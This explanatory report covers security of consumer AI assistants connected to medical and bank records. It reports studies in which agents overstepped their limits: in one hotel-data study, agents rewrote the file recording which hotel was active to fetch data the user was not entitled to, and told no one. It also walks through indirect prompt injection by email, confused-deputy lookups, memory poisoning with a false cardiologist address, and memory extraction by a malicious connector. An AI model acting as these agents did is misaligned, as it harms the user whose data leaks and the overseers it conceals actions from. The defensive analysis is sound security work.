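# Attack resistance and audit in consumer AI assistants that hold health and financial records

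## The assistants, the records they hold and who might misuse them

A consumer AI assistant is a chatbot or agent, sold to individuals, that answers questions and may act through connected services. Until recently these assistants had only what a person typed or uploaded, but in 2026 they began to read records at the source. Christakis, in *The health AI agent rush*, counted five companies that launched products between January and March linking a chatbot to medical records, and OpenAI's ChatGPT can now also read a person's bank transactions and credit report. Connected records are the health or financial data that a user has let an assistant fetch from a hospital, bank, credit bureau or device.

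Assistants are more useful when they hold a user's records. A lab result is easier to interpret alongside last year's, and an assistant can answer a question about a drug more safely if it has the user's list of allergies. But holding these records also gives a program access to very private data when that program follows instructions in ordinary language and often reads text written by strangers.

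### From consent to reply

An assistant answers from connected records in four steps: the user consents, a connector fetches the data, the data enters the model's context, and the model replies or calls a tool. A connector, which companies also call an app or plugin, is software that lets the assistant read from or act on an outside service.

Anthropic's *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude* is a detailed public walk-through of the first two steps. Claude is Anthropic's assistant, and HealthEx is a company that gathers a patient's records from many hospitals and clinics. The user picks HealthEx in Claude's settings. CLEAR, an identity-checking firm, asks for a selfie and photographs of a government ID. The user then authorises HealthEx to collect the records and Claude to connect to them, each for up to a year, and can withdraw consent at any time. Next, the user logs in to each hospital's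 portal and agrees to let the hospital release data to HealthEx. HealthEx takes 10 to 30 minutes to gather all the records.

The language model becomes involved only when the user asks a question, such as what a cholesterol result means. The model issues a tool call, which is a structured request that ordinary software carries out. The connector returns the matching results, and the software adds them to the context. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply, including the company's instructions, the user's messages, records and fetched pages. The model then writes its answer or calls another tool, perhaps to search the web or send an email, and the result is also added to the context. Anthropic says Claude retrieves only the data it needs for the question, but those data still go into the same context as everything else.

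Products differ in whether they store a copy of the records between questions. ChatGPT keeps a synced copy, which OpenAI deletes from its systems within 30 days after the user disconnects the source, according to the company's *Health in ChatGPT*. Copilot Health opens the records during a conversation and does not store them, but it keeps the conversations themselves for 18 months by default, according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*. With both products, though, anything the assistant has already quoted in a reply stays in the chat history after the user disconnects the hospital, so someone who opens an old chat could still find a diagnosis there.

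### The products in December 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI launched a separate health space in ChatGPT for a limited group. On July 23 it opened Health in ChatGPT to adults across the US and stopped requiring people to enter that space first. OpenAI explained in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access had taken place outside it. With the user's permission, connected lab results, medications and visit notes can now inform a reply in any conversation. This is convenient, but it also means that a lab result may share a context with an unrelated web page, such as a restaurant's.

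Finances in ChatGPT uses two separate links, one through Plaid, a company that connects apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions, and one through the credit bureau Experian. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the feature cannot move money, pay bills or make trades, although plugins from other companies may do so through their own connections.

Microsoft launched Copilot Health on March 12, 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing Copilot Health*, it can access records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and provider organisations through HealthEx, and data from over 50 wearable devices. Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, launched Perplexity Health a week later. Perplexity Health gets records through b.well's data network (b.well, 2026). TechRepublic's *Perplexity Health Connects Medical Records and Wearables in New AI Push* (2026) describes a single dashboard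 for records, lab results and devices.

Anthropic announced its health connections on January 11, 2026. They include HealthEx, the lab-testing company Function Health, and the health data on a user's phone. Claude can read the phone data but not change it. It can also draft an email on an iPhone, but the user has to send it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps*. The January announcement opened HealthEx to Pro and Max subscribers, but Anthropic's walk-through mentions only Max, the more expensive plan.

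Amazon's Health AI can explain records, book appointments and send prescription renewals to a clinician at One Medical, Amazon's primary-care company. It began in the One Medical app in January and moved to Amazon's main site and app in March. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026) reported the move as complete, but Amazon described a gradual rollout that would reach everyone in the US "soon".

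Personal agents go furthest. OpenAI's, called dots, take on standing tasks and start work without a prompt, for example by noticing a higher internet bill and looking for a better deal. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended dots from the expensive Pro plan to Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots can now sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and US users can approve purchases that a dot proposes. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI is also rolling out Health inside dots, so an agent that acts unprompted can draw on medical records. Meta sells a rival called Muse.

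| Product | Who can use it | As of | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health in ChatGPT | US users on Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | December 2026 | OpenAI |
| Finances in ChatGPT | US users on Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | December 2026 | OpenAI |
| Dots | Plus, Pro and business plans, worldwide | December 2026 | OpenAI |
| Copilot Health | Preview for US adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium | August 2026 | Microsoft |
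| Claude with Apple Health | US subscribers on Pro and Max, in beta | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Amazon Health AI | US customers, in stages | March 2026 | Amazon |
| Perplexity Health | US subscribers on Pro and Max, in stages | March 2026 | TechRepublic |

### One user and one stranger's email

Suppose a user has connected lab results, bank transactions and an email account to the same assistant. ChatGPT already offers links to all three. The user asks the assistant to go through the new mail and list what needs an answer. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions for the assistant to send the user's records to an outside address.

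The user consented to the access by deliberately connecting all three sources. The email connector works as intended when it fetches the message, which places the stranger's text in the context alongside the user's request. If the model treats that text as an instruction, it can call one tool to read the lab results and another to email them out. This is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it, and it requires no stolen password or broken encryption.

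A read-only bank connection protects the user's balance but does little to protect the transaction history. That history can leak if the assistant can read it through one connector and send data out by some other path.

### Who might misuse an assistant

Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, would like an agent to handle his paperwork but will not give Muse or dots access to his email, bank details or health records. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* he worried that someone could take advantage of the agent, and that the agent could go beyond what its user told it to do. An agent can overstep in this way without an attacker. At least five parties could try to take advantage of it, and they start from very different positions.

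The account holder already owns the records, so has little to gain by extracting them. The holder may instead want to get past the assistant's limits, for instance on medical advice or on actions the company has ruled out. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to talk a model past limits that its developer trained or told it to keep. The holder may also try to get other people's data, by enrolling under a relative's identity or by probing for a fault that mixes up accounts. OpenAI intends Health only for a user's own records, and HealthEx's check of face and ID serves the same purpose. In a well-built system, a jailbreak gives no access beyond what the account already has. If it brings up a neighbour's lab results, the fault lies in the access checks behind the model, and training the model to refuse would not properly fix it.

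Someone else using the holder's account or device is a simpler and probably more common threat. A partner may know the phone's passcode, or a thief may have bought the password. Their requests look like the holder's own. They can read synced records, old chats and saved memories, and approve actions the assistant proposes. One login may now give them access that once required separate logins for the hospital, the bank and the mailbox. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index lists advice on compromised accounts and a feature that locks saved chats behind a PIN.

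The stranger in the example has no account, controls only text, and may never see a reply. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in an email, page or file so that the assistant obeys them when it reads them. Companies have known of the problem for some time. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reported that the company was concentrating on hidden instructions in web pages. The stranger can reach whatever the assistant's tools can reach, so each new connector extends that access. An agent with its own email address would also let strangers write to it directly, unless OpenAI restricts who may do so.

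The maker of a malicious connector has more direct access to the user's data. If a user adds a plugin that promises to find cheaper prescriptions, its maker receives whatever the assistant sends with each request, which could be a drug name or, if the model includes too much, a large part of a medical history. The maker also writes the text that comes back into the assistant's context, and that text can carry instructions just as an email can. ChatGPT lets people connect servers of their own choosing through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links, so OpenAI may never have dealt with the maker. A legitimate connector becomes equally dangerous if someone breaks into it. Christakis makes this point about b.well, HealthEx and similar intermediaries, each of which adds a weak point to the supply chain. An attacker who broke into one could take many patients' records without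 touching an assistant.

A provider's employee or contractor with access to stored conversations can read them without having to trick the model. Christakis compared five health products and found that the published limits on staff access were vague or missing for four of them, and that none used encryption that would stop the company from reading health conversations. The comparison relies on what the companies publish, and their internal controls may well be tighter. Users cannot tell, because none of the five has published a detailed security architecture or submitted to independent verification.

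### Why HIPAA seldom applies

American hospitals handle lab results under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Its protection generally does not follow the records, because it depends on which organisation holds them. The law binds "covered entities", which are healthcare providers, health plans and clearinghouses (firms that process health data for billing), and their "business associates", which handle patient data on their behalf. A company that receives a copy at the patient's request is working for the patient. In an analysis of Copilot Health, the law firm Epstein Becker Green concludes that consumer platforms of this kind are neither covered entities nor business associates.

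The companies mostly agree that HIPAA does not cover their consumer assistants. Microsoft states that HIPAA "does not apply to most direct-to-consumer wellness products". A hospital would need a business associate agreement before using Health in ChatGPT with patient data, and OpenAI does not offer one for that product. It has separate products for hospitals and clinicians. Anthropic describes HealthEx as following the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which is reassuring about HealthEx's practice but does not bring Claude under the statute.

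Amazon says it runs Health AI in a HIPAA-compliant environment and promises to use protected health information only as HIPAA permits, but Christakis says HIPAA covers none of the five products. Amazon's position looks plausible for records that come through One Medical, a medical provider. It is less clear what rules cover a question that a shopper with no tie to One Medical types into Amazon's site.

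Where HIPAA does not apply, Epstein Becker Green lists other laws that do: Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, under which the commission pursues unfair or deceptive conduct; the commission's rule on health data breaches; and state laws such as the California Consumer Privacy Act. Any other protection comes from contract, which in practice means a privacy policy that the company can change. The firm leaves open how regulators will hold these companies to reasonable standards of protection without HIPAA's security duties. For now, many of the defences in these products depend on what each company chooses to build.

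### What a defence can aim for

The realistic aim is to make misuse harder, limit what one successful attack exposes, and leave evidence. In the case of the stranger's email, a crude instruction should fail, so that the stranger has to study the assistant and try many versions. The version that finally works should expose only one lab result, rather than ten years of results and the bank statements. Someone should later be able to establish which record the assistant read, where it sent the data, and which email triggered it.

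Nobody can promise that the stranger will always fail, because the user wants the assistant to help with some requests that arrive by email. Suppose the user's new cardiologist also writes that morning, asking for the latest blood results before Thursday's appointment. A good assistant should notice the request and offer to help with it. Like the stranger's email, it is text from outside that asks for records to be sent to an outside address. The two differ in who sent them and what the user would want, and the assistant has to work that out from text that an attacker can imitate. OpenAI's safeguards for Health "help check that the sharing matches your request", which is a judgement about meaning and will sometimes be wrong. A rule that ignored every request in every email would stop this stranger, but it would also leave the cardiologist without an answer and would not stop the partner who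 knows the passcode.

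## Checking who may open which records

Before the model sees a lab result, ordinary software has to establish which account the request comes from and which records that account may open. Nobody can get around this check with persuasive wording, because the software compares credentials and does not interpret language. But it identifies only the account, so it cannot detect who is holding the phone or whether a stranger's email prompted the request.

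### From sign-in to access token

The user first signs in to the assistant. A password alone is weak protection, since people reuse passwords and thieves sell stolen ones. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof, such as a fingerprint or a code from an app, so a thief who has only the password cannot sign in. The company's server then starts a session by giving the browser or app a temporary credential, so the user does not have to sign in again for every message.

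After signing in to ChatGPT, a user must still link each source of hospital or bank records before ChatGPT can open them. This is usually done through OAuth, a standard that lets one service grant another limited access without sharing a password. OpenAI's *Authentication*, a guide for connector developers, describes the steps. ChatGPT sends the user to the outside service's sign-in page, where the user logs in, reviews the permissions ChatGPT requests, and consents. The service then returns a one-time code, which ChatGPT exchanges for an access token, a revocable key limited to certain data.

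ChatGPT attaches the token to each later request, and the connector's server should check each time that the token has a valid signature from a trusted issuer, has not expired, covers the kind of data requested, and was meant for that server. Without the last check, a token for a fitness app might open a medical-records connector. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification makes this check mandatory. If any check fails, the server refuses the request and the user has to sign in again. OpenAI leaves these checks to the connector's developer, so the protection depends on that developer's code.

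The model does not need the token. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), which addresses business customers, ChatGPT never receives the user's password for the outside service, and OpenAI keeps tokens out of the model's input. A planted instruction therefore cannot make the model reveal one. OpenAI also uses short-lived access tokens and discards each almost immediately after the call, but it must store an encrypted, longer-lived credential to obtain new ones. An attacker who stole a working token from storage or a log could still use it, and the requests would look legitimate to the server.

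A token can also grant too much access. If a connector does not specify which permissions it requires, Claude requests those that the connector's sign-in service publishes, and Anthropic warns that these may exceed what the connector needs. This falls short of least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the access its task needs. The user can later withdraw the permission in Claude or at the outside service.

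### Bank, credit bureau and hospital

To link a bank to ChatGPT, the user signs in through Plaid and selects the institutions to connect. The bank may require a multi-factor code or the answer to a security question before it releases any data, and OpenAI tells users to complete these steps directly with the bank. Robinson (2026), Plaid's chief technology officer, writes in *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance* that people decide what to share and can manage access through Plaid's portal.

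After that, the data sync automatically. The bank may occasionally ask for another check, but someone who opens ChatGPT a week later will usually see the transactions without logging in to the bank. In practice, the transaction history is now protected by the ChatGPT sign-in. A user who has multi-factor authentication at the bank but not on ChatGPT has made that history easier to steal.

To link Experian, the user proves their identity and authorises access through Experian's own form. OpenAI tells users to enter personal details and verification codes in that form, not in the chat. OpenAI then receives the connection status and the credit data the user authorised.

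Details typed into the chat would enter the context and normally stay in the history, so the model might repeat them or a tool call might send them to another company. A leaked Social Security number is worse than a leaked credit score, because it can help an impostor pass identity checks elsewhere and is hard to change. A verification code expires quickly, but until then somebody else might use it to complete the form. For similar reasons, OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit outside developers' plugins from collecting government identifiers, passwords or one-time codes.

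For medical records, ChatGPT sends the user through the provider's sign-in and consent pages. Other apps use national record-sharing networks, where the patient may have no login at the hospital holding the records. According to CommonWell (2025), one such network, patient requests under the national framework, TEFCA, require Identity Assurance Level 2, a strict standard for proving identity. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) describes in *Health Gorilla* how the network of that name applies this standard. The network accepts identity checks only from CLEAR or ID.me, then verifies the requester and the purpose before releasing the records.

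CMS's *Bairwise LLC* describes a demonstration in which a conversational health app called Well fetched a patient's records after an identity check, without any portal login. This helps people who have forgotten their portal passwords, but an impostor who passes that one check might obtain records from many hospitals. Claude's HealthEx route requires both an identity check and each hospital's login. Epic, which makes hospital record software, limits the exposure in another way, by letting the patient choose which organisations share data and issuing a separate token for each.

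### Whose records to fetch

Suppose the user asks what their latest cholesterol result means. In a safe design, the model produces a tool call like this:

```
get_lab_results(test="cholesterol")
```

The model's call to the server contains no name or patient number. The server takes the user's identity from the verified session or token and looks up that person's results. Even if someone misleads the model, it cannot request another person's results.

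The unsafe version has one more field:

```
get_lab_results(patient_id="48213", test="cholesterol")
```

The model now supplies the patient number, which it takes from its context. That number could be a typing error, a relative's number from an old letter, or a number that a stranger put in an email. If the server accepts the number without checking it, a wrong one opens another patient's file. Instructing the model to use only the user's own number gives limited protection, because the instruction is only part of the text that influences the model's output. In *Security & Privacy*, OpenAI tells developers to validate every input on the server, even if the model provided it.

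A test of Google's Agent Payments Protocol shows what can happen when the model has this choice. The protocol lets an agent shop for a user and uses digital signatures to record what the user approved. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, January 2026) describes a shopping system that the researchers built to the protocol's specification. Its four agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one of them retrieved users' payment and shipping details. All the data were synthetic. In 10 trials, the researchers played a malicious user who tried to get other people's details.

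Two of the 10 trials exposed another user's data, and in three more the system went part of the way towards retrieving it. In a typical failure, the system accepted an identity stated in the conversation and did not verify it again. The signatures worked throughout, but they protect the purchase the user approved and do not control whose details an agent looks up beforehand. Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 51%), and the researchers tested their own build, so the result is weak evidence of how often a commercial service would leak data. It does show that the protocol does not prevent the mistake. Debi and colleagues recommend checking data access against the authenticated identity, outside the model, but they did not test this fix.

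*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) calls this kind of failure a confused deputy, meaning that an agent uses its own wider permissions for a user who lacks them. One fix is to keep the patient number in the call and have the server confirm that the user may open that file. This works if each user may open only one file, but it works less well for a parent or carer whose login covers several people, because the model can still pick the wrong person's file and the server will approve it.

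Baig, Gillani and colleagues measured this with hotel data in *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026). Their test user was entitled to three hotels but was working in one, and asked for figures from another of the three under a plausible business pretext. When the model named the hotel, 26 of 41 trials produced an out-of-scope request, and a server with correct validation granted all 26. Claude Opus 5 made the request in all 18 of its trials, while three versions of GPT-5.6 declined in all 15 of theirs. With a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's data, Claude made the request in none of 18 trials. Instructions can therefore work, but a developer would have to retest them with each new model.

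The researchers then removed the hotel field. Across 56 trials with the same pretext, the server never accepted a call naming another hotel, but 12 trials still returned the wrong hotel's data. In those trials, the agents used their ability to run commands on the computer to change or replace the file that recorded which hotel was in use, and none of them told the user. Removing the field is therefore not enough. The server must also take the hotel's identity from something the agent cannot rewrite, such as a signed token.

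Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three control which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. Unless the developer adds that check, an agent permitted to issue refunds could send one to any account the model specifies.

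The safe design prevents the stranger's email from obtaining a neighbour's lab results, but the email may still obtain the user's own, because the session is genuine, the token is valid, and the records belong to the account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and text in one message leads the agent to make a payment. The payment service can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that the message caused the request.

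### The right account in the wrong hands

Account takeover defeats these checks because the intruder is using an account that is allowed to open the records. Multi-factor authentication protects sign-in, but someone who steals the session afterwards, for instance with malware that copies it from a browser, can skip both the password and the code. Short sessions limit how long a stolen session works, and a way to sign out every device lets victims who notice the theft end it.

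If a family shares a tablet with ChatGPT open on it, anyone who picks it up can ask about the owner's test results without having to steal the device. A controlling partner is harder to stop, because they know the passcode and may also receive the verification codes or have set up the account. They can also stand beside the user and insist on seeing the records. Records of medical visits and bank transactions are especially dangerous for such a partner to see, since they could reveal a pregnancy or money the user has set aside to leave.

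With fresh authentication, the assistant would ask for a face scan, fingerprint or passcode again just before carrying out a sensitive request, even if the session is still valid. This should stop most people who pick up an unlocked phone, and most thieves who have only a stolen session. It would do little against a partner who knows the passcode, and nothing against one who forces the user to comply. It also wouldn't stop the stranger's email if the real user passes the check without realising what the assistant is about to do.

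A face scan for every use would also be inconvenient. ChatGPT can now draw on health data in any conversation, so people would soon get irritated and turn the scans off. Personal agents such as dots work while the user is away and can't be scanned. It seems more sensible to save the extra check for actions such as linking a new hospital, exporting a full history or changing the account's recovery address, and to let an agent's sensitive requests wait until the user returns.

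Health in ChatGPT has a permission setting that ranges from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and the default is "Allow low-risk actions". A stricter setting gives the user more chances to notice an unwanted action. But approving a prompt doesn't prove the user's identity, because anyone holding the unlocked phone can approve it.

### Carers, children and other people's files

A daughter who manages her father's appointments has a good reason to see his records. If she uses his login, she can probably see everything, and any access log will show his name instead of hers. With delegated access, she would have her own login and his permission to see only what she needs, perhaps medications and appointments but not psychiatric notes. He could withdraw that permission without changing his password. A controlling relative could press him to grant access, and someone has to decide what happens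 if he can no longer consent. Delegated access is still much safer than a shared password because the system can tell the two people apart.

OpenAI does not describe an arrangement like this for Health. It advises anyone exploring another person's information to use a separate account, or a separate project with uploaded files and its own memory. This keeps the father's diagnosis from affecting answers about the daughter's health, but it does not establish that he agreed to the use of his information.

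Uploads generally bypass the checks described so far. When the assistant fetches a record through a connector, a hospital or network has at least decided that the account may have it. An uploaded PDF of someone else's blood test comes with no such decision, and the assistant cannot determine whether the uploader is that person's carer or ex-husband. A name on the page that differs from the account holder's proves little, because it would differ in either case.

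Parental controls let a parent with a linked account turn Health off for a teenager, which disconnects the sources and deletes the synced data but leaves existing chats in place. The teenager can see the setting but cannot change it while the accounts remain linked. If the parent turns Health back on, the teenager has to reconnect everything. The control OpenAI describes does not give the parent access to the records. It suits a family worried about a 14-year-old sharing medical data with a chatbot, but does not help a parent who needs to manage a sick child's care.

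### What connector vetting can show

Every connector adds another developer whose access checks the user has to rely on. Before listing one publicly, OpenAI requires the developer to verify their identity or business. It then scans the connector's tools and may review them manually, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. Afterwards it rescans them periodically. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and if a developer changes an existing tool, the old description stays live until the new one passes.

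These scans cover the descriptions of tools, not the program behind them. That program runs on the developer's server, where changes take effect immediately and many need no new review. A connector could pass every check in March and start keeping copies of medical queries in April. Reviewers also test with a demo account containing sample data, which the developer must provide without multi-factor authentication. Testing with one demo account is unlikely to reveal that customer A can open customer B's file, unless reviewers deliberately try to open another account's records.

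Listing rules help somewhat. OpenAI forbids plugins from collecting payment-card data or protected health information. "Protected health information" is a HIPAA term, and it is unclear whether it covers a drug name a consumer types into a chat. Plugins must also label their tools accurately, for example as read-only, but OpenAI notes that the labels do not replace authorisation.

Anthropic's *Connector verification* describes labels that show users how much review a connector has had. "Verified" means the company has examined the connector for quality and security, "Community" means it has passed only automated checks, and "Custom" means the user added it without any review. This is better than a single approved list because users can see how closely each connector was reviewed. But Anthropic states that verification "isn’t a security audit" and warns that developers can change their tools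 at any time.

A review done in advance cannot show what a developer will later do with data, or whether someone will break into the server. If OpenAI suspects that an app is malicious, it can disable the app immediately and remove it from the directory. Disabling the app stops further requests, but records the developer has already received are on a server OpenAI does not control.

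## Limiting what the model can see and remember

Access checks do not stop instructions in a stranger's email, because they take effect inside the user's own session. A provider can reduce the data these instructions can reach by keeping sensitive records in a separate compartment, removing data before the model sees it, and limiting what the assistant remembers. These measures help even when the model follows the instructions, because it cannot send data it never received. But they also make the assistant less convenient, which is why OpenAI gave up much of its health compartment in 2026.

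### How OpenAI opened its health compartment

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a space with its own conversations, files, connected apps and memories. Health information would "never" flow back into ordinary chats. An app the user had already connected to ChatGPT needed separate permission to work with health data and had to pass an extra security review. OpenAI also promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in the space.

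This design would have kept the lab results from the stranger. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail in an ordinary chat, which cannot open the health compartment whatever instructions the email contains. Other emails in the same mailbox would still have been exposed.

The barrier kept Health information out of ordinary chats, but it did not keep information from ordinary chats out of Health. ChatGPT could bring in details such as a recent move, so a falsehood planted in an ordinary chat might have entered the same way. Health chats could also search the web, which put text from strangers into the same context as medical records. The barrier therefore reduced the exposure of medical records to untrusted text but did not eliminate it.

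The barrier between health records and ordinary chats was also inconvenient for testers, because health details were often relevant elsewhere, such as a food allergy when planning meals. The July redesign removed the guarantee that an ordinary chat could not open a user's records. OpenAI now relies on permission settings and its check on sharing, which depend on a correct judgement each time, whereas the old barrier required no judgement. OpenAI also gives health data extra encryption, which helps against someone who steals the stored files but not against a model that is allowed to read them.

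OpenAI has also narrowed its promise about training. In July it ruled out training on connected records and on any conversation that used them, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated November 19, excludes only the synced records. Unless the user has turned model improvement off, OpenAI may now train on conversations that refer to those records and on content derived from them, such as a reply that quotes a synced lab report.

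People who used the early version still have their earlier chats and uploaded files in a Health Project, which keeps part of the old design: memories from the project cannot personalise chats elsewhere. According to OpenAI, this material does not move to the new Health tab automatically. The project's limit on memories does not cover records that the same person connects through the new tab, and any chat may use those records with permission.

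Microsoft still stores Copilot Health data separately from other Copilot conversations and does not share health chats with the general assistant. Summarising email in ordinary Copilot should therefore not expose a user's lab results. Information can enter from outside once, when new users may let Copilot Health review their old chats and choose what to add to a Health Profile, an editable summary of details such as age, medical history and goals. The separation causes the same inconvenience that OpenAI's testers ran into, because the general assistant won't have access to an allergy recorded in Copilot Health.

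Any compartment depends on the software that enforces it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions* mentions a bug that led Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from Copilot Health, to process emails marked confidential.

### Removing data before the model sees it

A compartment determines which conversations can open a record. A provider can also limit what the assistant can do with a record, or how much of the record enters the context.

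Even an attacker who completely deceives the model cannot use it to pay a bill or change an account setting through Finances, because the read-only links have no function for either. Health also cannot change hospital records, but ChatGPT keeps its own list of the user's conditions, medications and family history, which it can edit during a conversation. If a planted instruction made ChatGPT remove a drug from this list, the hospital's record would stay the same, but the change could still distort later advice. ChatGPT shows a confirmation after each update, so an attentive user might notice it.

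Software can also hide part of a record. The model needs an account's name and perhaps the last four digits of its number to tell a checking account from a savings account. A connector can withhold the other digits with almost no loss of usefulness, and a stranger who obtains the last four cannot set up a payment with them.

Tax Checkup, a part of OpenAI's Finances, estimates what the user will owe or get back. When the user uploads a tax document, the software extracts information from it, tries to remove Social Security numbers, and passes only the extracted information to the model. If the removal works, no instruction can make the model reveal the numbers. OpenAI says only that it "aims" to remove them, which is sensible because a poor scan or an unusual layout could make the software miss one.

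The protection covers only documents uploaded during the checkup. The model may still receive a Social Security number from a file the user uploaded earlier or in another conversation, or from information ChatGPT retrieves through Gmail or a web browser. In the running example, if an accountant once emailed the user last year's tax return, the email connector could place the full number in the same context as the stranger's message. To close the gap, OpenAI would need to filter everything that enters the context. That is harder than filtering tax forms, because a nine-digit number in an email could be an order number.

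### What bank transactions reveal

Even if the removal works perfectly and the stranger gets only three months of transactions, with no account numbers or lab results, the list might still include a payment to a cancer clinic followed by regular pharmacy charges, or weekly payments to a therapist. Salary deposits usually name the employer. Supermarket and petrol purchases suggest where the user lives, and a run of charges from abroad suggests the house is empty.

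Finances works out subscriptions, recurring bills and monthly spending from this data, and a stranger with a copy could do the same. The stranger could then write a far more convincing second email that named the user's real insurer and the exact amount of the last premium.

A health compartment only partly protects health information if the assistant can read bank transactions outside it, because those can show payments to clinics. Removing the names of shops and clinics would help, but the assistant could no longer find a forgotten subscription. Limiting how much transaction data the assistant receives preserves more of its usefulness. A question about this month's groceries needs one total, or at most a month of supermarket purchases, and a connector that returns only those keeps clinic payments out of the model's context.

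### How memory carries facts and falsehoods

Memory is information that an assistant keeps from earlier activity and adds to the context of later conversations. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not create memories directly from connected medical records, but this gives limited protection because conversations about those records can still create memories. For example, if a user discusses a raised blood sugar result, ChatGPT might remember that the user is managing diabetes and use this when helping with a recipe from an unfamiliar website.

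A remembered detail can leave ChatGPT even without an attacker, because ChatGPT may use memories to write better web searches, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. Finances has its own memories, which OpenAI uses specifically for conversations about money, but those conversations can take place anywhere in ChatGPT.

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an assistant to save a false fact or an instruction, which then affects later conversations. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page names a fake emergency travel service. The assistant saves the name as a useful fact and recommends the service a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled.

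In the running example, the stranger could claim that the cardiologist's office has a new email address instead of asking for records. If the assistant saves the address, nothing happens until the user asks it to send the cardiologist some blood results, which it then sends to the stranger. A check on whether the sharing matches the user's request may well pass, because the user did ask for it and the recipient appears to be the cardiologist.

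Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested attacks of this kind in 16 scenarios, using emails and calendar invitations. They combined five memory systems with four models and first gave each agent the memories of an ordinary five-day working week. The agents stored about 98% of the planted messages, and the average activation rate, or how often a planted memory later steered the agent, was about 60%. Because the models were mostly small and cheap and the email tools were simulated, the results are better evidence about common memory designs than about any product on sale.

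How freely an agent saves and reloads memories greatly affects how often attacks succeed. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran the same model in two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes saves more and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw looks up memories only when it calls a search tool. On average, attacks wrote to memory in 67% of attempts on Hermes and 34% on OpenClaw. Of the entries written, 65% influenced a later session on Hermes and 17% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw. Saving and loading less memory makes an agent less helpful on long tasks, but here it prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

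Existing memories may protect an agent too. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that a known attack on health-record agents was much less effective when the memory already held legitimate entries. Torres and colleagues still got high attack success rates with a pre-filled memory, though they used a different attack and only five days of entries. A long history probably helps in some cases, but a provider shouldn't count on it.

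### Screening what the assistant saves

A provider can check a memory before the assistant saves it and again before the assistant uses it. Torres and colleagues built a defence that does both. In its middle setting, a language model scores each proposed memory, and ordinary software calculates the risk:

```
risk = type × (1 − origin)
```

"Type" runs from 0 for a plain fact to 1 for an instruction, and "origin" runs from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user's own statement. The software rejects any memory with a risk of 0.6 or more. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in one has a risk of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 and is rejected.

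The cardiologist's false address would probably pass. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, which gives a risk of 0.08, and a doctor's address could easily meet the software's minimum for usefulness. The strictest setting addresses this by having the model score each memory on whether it could redirect messages or contradicts earlier entries. Torres and colleagues report that the defence greatly reduced successful attacks and kept the agents useful. However, it relies on a language model's judgement, and an attacker can try to deceive that model too.

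Ordinary injection detectors are a poor substitute, because a false fact doesn't have to look like an instruction. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation but only 43% of those disguised as ordinary information. They recommend recording each memory's source so that the agent can give less weight to untrusted ones. Forcepoint proposes holding any new memory that contradicts an old one until the user confirms it. This would catch the false address if the assistant already knew the real one, but it would miss a false address for a new cardiologist, because there would be no earlier entry to contradict.

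The trust threshold also has to be tuned. In the health-record experiments, setting it too high blocked every entry, and setting it too low let subtle attacks through.

### Extracting memories through a connector

An attacker may also want to read a user's memories. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the maker of a malicious tool could do this. Providers normally separate each user's memories, so one user cannot query another's. But an assistant looks up the user's own memories while it works and may include them in a request to a tool, which the tool's maker can read.

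The researchers gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini a long-term memory of 200 records from a medical dataset and connected it to a tool they controlled. When users called the tool as often as needed, their attack extracted 80.0% of the records (160). The best of three earlier methods, adapted for comparison, extracted 30.0%. With only 20 calls from users, the new attack extracted 47.0%.

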